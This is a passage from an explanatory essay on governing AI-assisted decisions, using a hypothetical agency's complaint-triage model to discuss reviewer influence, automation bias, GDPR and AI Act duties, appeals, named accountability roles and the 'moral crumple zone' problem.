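All three tests are about influence, and none gives a percentage. An organisation might be tempted to use the rate at which reviewers agree with the model, but this is misleading, because an accurate model deserves a lot of agreement. Suppose the agency lets a model recommend which complaints to close without action, and an employee confirms each one. In a month she sees 1,000 such recommendations and reverses 4, all of them rightly. What this says about her depends on how many of the 1,000 were wrong:

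| Wrong recommendations, estimated from a blind sample | Reversed by the employee | Share of mistakes she caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 80 | 4 | 5% |

The agreement rate is 99.6% in both rows. In the first, she is doing her job with a good model. In the second, 95% of the model's mistakes become the agency's decisions, and it would be hard to argue that she is the one deciding. The agency can tell which row applies only if other staff read a random sample of the same complaints without seeing the recommendation.

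Besides numbers, she needs to know that the recommendation came from a model, to see the full complaint, and to be able to reverse the recommendation without asking permission. McDonald had no real power to reverse anything, and nobody had told him about ChatGPT.

Most of the agency's letters don't even get a recommendation, because code puts everything below the cut-off in the ordinary queue. The model and the cut-off together then decide that the customer waits. For most letters, a longer wait is probably not significant enough for article 22 to apply, but refusing compensation in the same way would be different.

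### Reasons, review and appeal

Under article 22's exceptions, an organisation may make a fully automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. The organisation must still provide safeguards. In the cases of contract and consent, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give a point of view, and to contest the decision. Under article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

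The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case against the Austrian branch of the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her interests against the company's.

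A deployer of a language model can't put a true formula for the decision into words, but it can share most of its record of the case. If the same version of the model is still available, the deployer can also rerun the case with one detail changed and report whether the result changes. For a refused claim, "the model classed your letter as reporting no fault, and it would have done the same without the sentence about the refund" is more useful and more honest than a justification generated by the model.

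The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. The main rules that bear on a model's judgements are these:

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, articles 15 and 22 | Organisations that make significant, solely automated decisions about people | Information about the logic, and safeguards such as human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
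| AI Act, articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, which each keeps for at least six months if it controls them |
| AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | The same | A design that people can oversee, and overseers with the competence, training and authority to do it |
| AI Act, article 86 | Deployers of most listed high-risk systems | A clear explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |
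| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff, human oversight and a way to appeal |

The Act's high-risk duties on logs and oversight now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. The US memorandum is an instruction to agencies, not a statute. It gave them a year to implement its minimum practices and lets senior officials grant waivers.

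Much of this may not apply to the agency's hazard question. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting emergency calls but doesn't obviously include sorting letters about household goods. A US federal agency doing the same work would find it harder to argue that its system isn't high-impact, because a missed letter could affect somebody's safety. In either place, the agency has good reason to explain its decisions and offer an appeal before a court rules on whether it must.

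An appeal should go to somebody who hasn't handled the letter and who forms her own view before she sees the model's answer. She needs the whole file, anything new the customer sends, and the power to change the outcome. If she only checks that staff followed the procedure, she will uphold any mistake the procedure itself causes.

People can also appeal only if they know a decision has been made. The customer with the browning plug doesn't know that a model answered "no", and she may assume from the silence that an inspector is on the way. The agency could send every customer in the ordinary queue a short message saying that software has sorted their letter as not urgent and giving a number to ring if the product could hurt someone. That would cost very little and might catch some of the 47 or so letters a month that the model misses. The number of calls would be a poor guide to the error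 rate, because confident customers are more likely to ring than frightened or busy ones.

### Who answers for what at the agency

To the customer, the agency as a whole is answerable, and its head should be the one who says so. Inside the agency, "everyone is responsible for safety" would leave nobody with a reason to rerun the tests on a Friday afternoon. It should therefore write down one person's name, and a deputy's, for each part of the system:

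| Part | Who answers for it | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Head of product safety policy | Confirm that the agency may lawfully ask it and act on it; define "hazard"; approve each edition of the codebook |
| Validation | Senior analyst outside the project team | Refuse approval if the model fails criteria fixed in advance |
| The threshold | Chief inspector | Decide how many missed hazards are worth how much reading, and obtain the staff to do it |
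| Review | Manager of the reading team | Set the workload; protect readers who overrule the model |
| Monitoring | Manager of the running service | Switch the model off and send every letter to people |
| Appeal | Complaints officer outside the reading team | Get the full record and change the outcome |

A small agency could give two of these jobs to the same person, but no one should validate their own work or hear appeals against it. The right-hand column matters most, because a monitoring manager who notices that the error rate has doubled, but needs three signatures to stop the system, can't fairly be held answerable for the letters it continues to miss.

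Who is answerable for the handling of the heater letter depends on what went wrong. In its record, "hazard" had a probability of 0.01, below the 0.02 cut-off for human reading. If the codebook covered fires but didn't mention overheating, the head of policy is answerable for the gap. If the codebook was clear but the test set contained no letters about plugs or cables, the senior analyst is answerable. If the supplier switched to a new version in September and nobody reran the tests, the monitoring manager is. The agency may also have a claim against the supplier if the contract required notice of such changes. And if the customer rang twice and nobody opened her file, the complaints officer is answerable for that.

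It is also possible that everyone did what they were supposed to. In the reliability table earlier, 30 of the 6,000 letters with a stated probability of 1% reported hazards, and reading all 6,000 would have cost more than missing those 30. The chief inspector who set the cut-off therefore accepted about 30 missed hazards a month, and the heater letter was one of them. She is answerable for that choice even if it was sensible, and telling the customer that "the model got it wrong" would hide it. She should be able to say that the agency knew it would miss some letters, how many it expected to miss, and what it had put in place to catch them later.

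The Veterans Affairs review seems to have lacked this kind of division, since the engineer who wrote the tool and the department that used it both said in their defence that staff had checked the results.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

One danger of giving people named responsibilities is that an organisation can put a junior employee at the end of an automated process, give her too little time and no real power, and then blame her when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the people who chose it.

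This could easily happen at the agency. Suppose the manager of the reading team expects each reader to clear 400 letters in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds a letter, when a proper reading takes three minutes. If a reader then passes the heater letter with one click, the record will include her name but not the manager's.

The grants case supports the objection up to a point. McDonald's name and email address were on the notices, so a grantee who received one would naturally have blamed him. McMahon held that DOGE, not McDonald, had made the decision, but reaching that ruling took a year of litigation, thousands of documents and sworn testimony. Neither a customer with a scorched carpet nor the employee who clicked can expect anyone to go to that trouble for them.

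McDonald was partly a victim, but he held the legal power over the grants and could have refused to let DOGE use his name. That would have taken some courage. Two days before most of the notices went out, Fox had written to him that there was "pressure from the top" and that DOGE would "prefer" him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. A reviewer who has no control over decisions may therefore still have some control over whether to vouch for them. How much blame she deserves depends on the consequences she would have faced for refusing.

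We can meet this objection by matching what people answer for to what they control. A reader at the agency can answer for reading carefully in the time she has, and for reporting that the time is too short. She can't answer for the 400 letters a day, because her manager set that number, or for letters that the cut-off excluded. To show what she controlled, the record should list beside her name how long she had, what the screen showed her and whether she had raised a problem. If every reader misses a third of the known hazards that the agency mixes into their work, the fault almost certainly lies in how the agency has organised the review, and the manager should answer for it.

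The weakness of this reply is that the people who would have to write the rules benefit from leaving them vague. A nominal reviewer lets an organisation argue that its decisions aren't "solely" automated and that article 22 doesn't apply. The SCHUFA ruling made that argument riskier, but a regulator or a court still has to investigate. Outside pressure helps, for example from an auditor who asks for the share of the model's mistakes that reviewers catch instead of a chart showing that a person approved every case.

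If the agency can't give its readers enough time and the power to say no, it would do better to take their names off the decisions. It would then have to describe the process as automated, meet any legal duties that follow, and leave the chief inspector and the head of policy to defend the question and the cut-off they chose.
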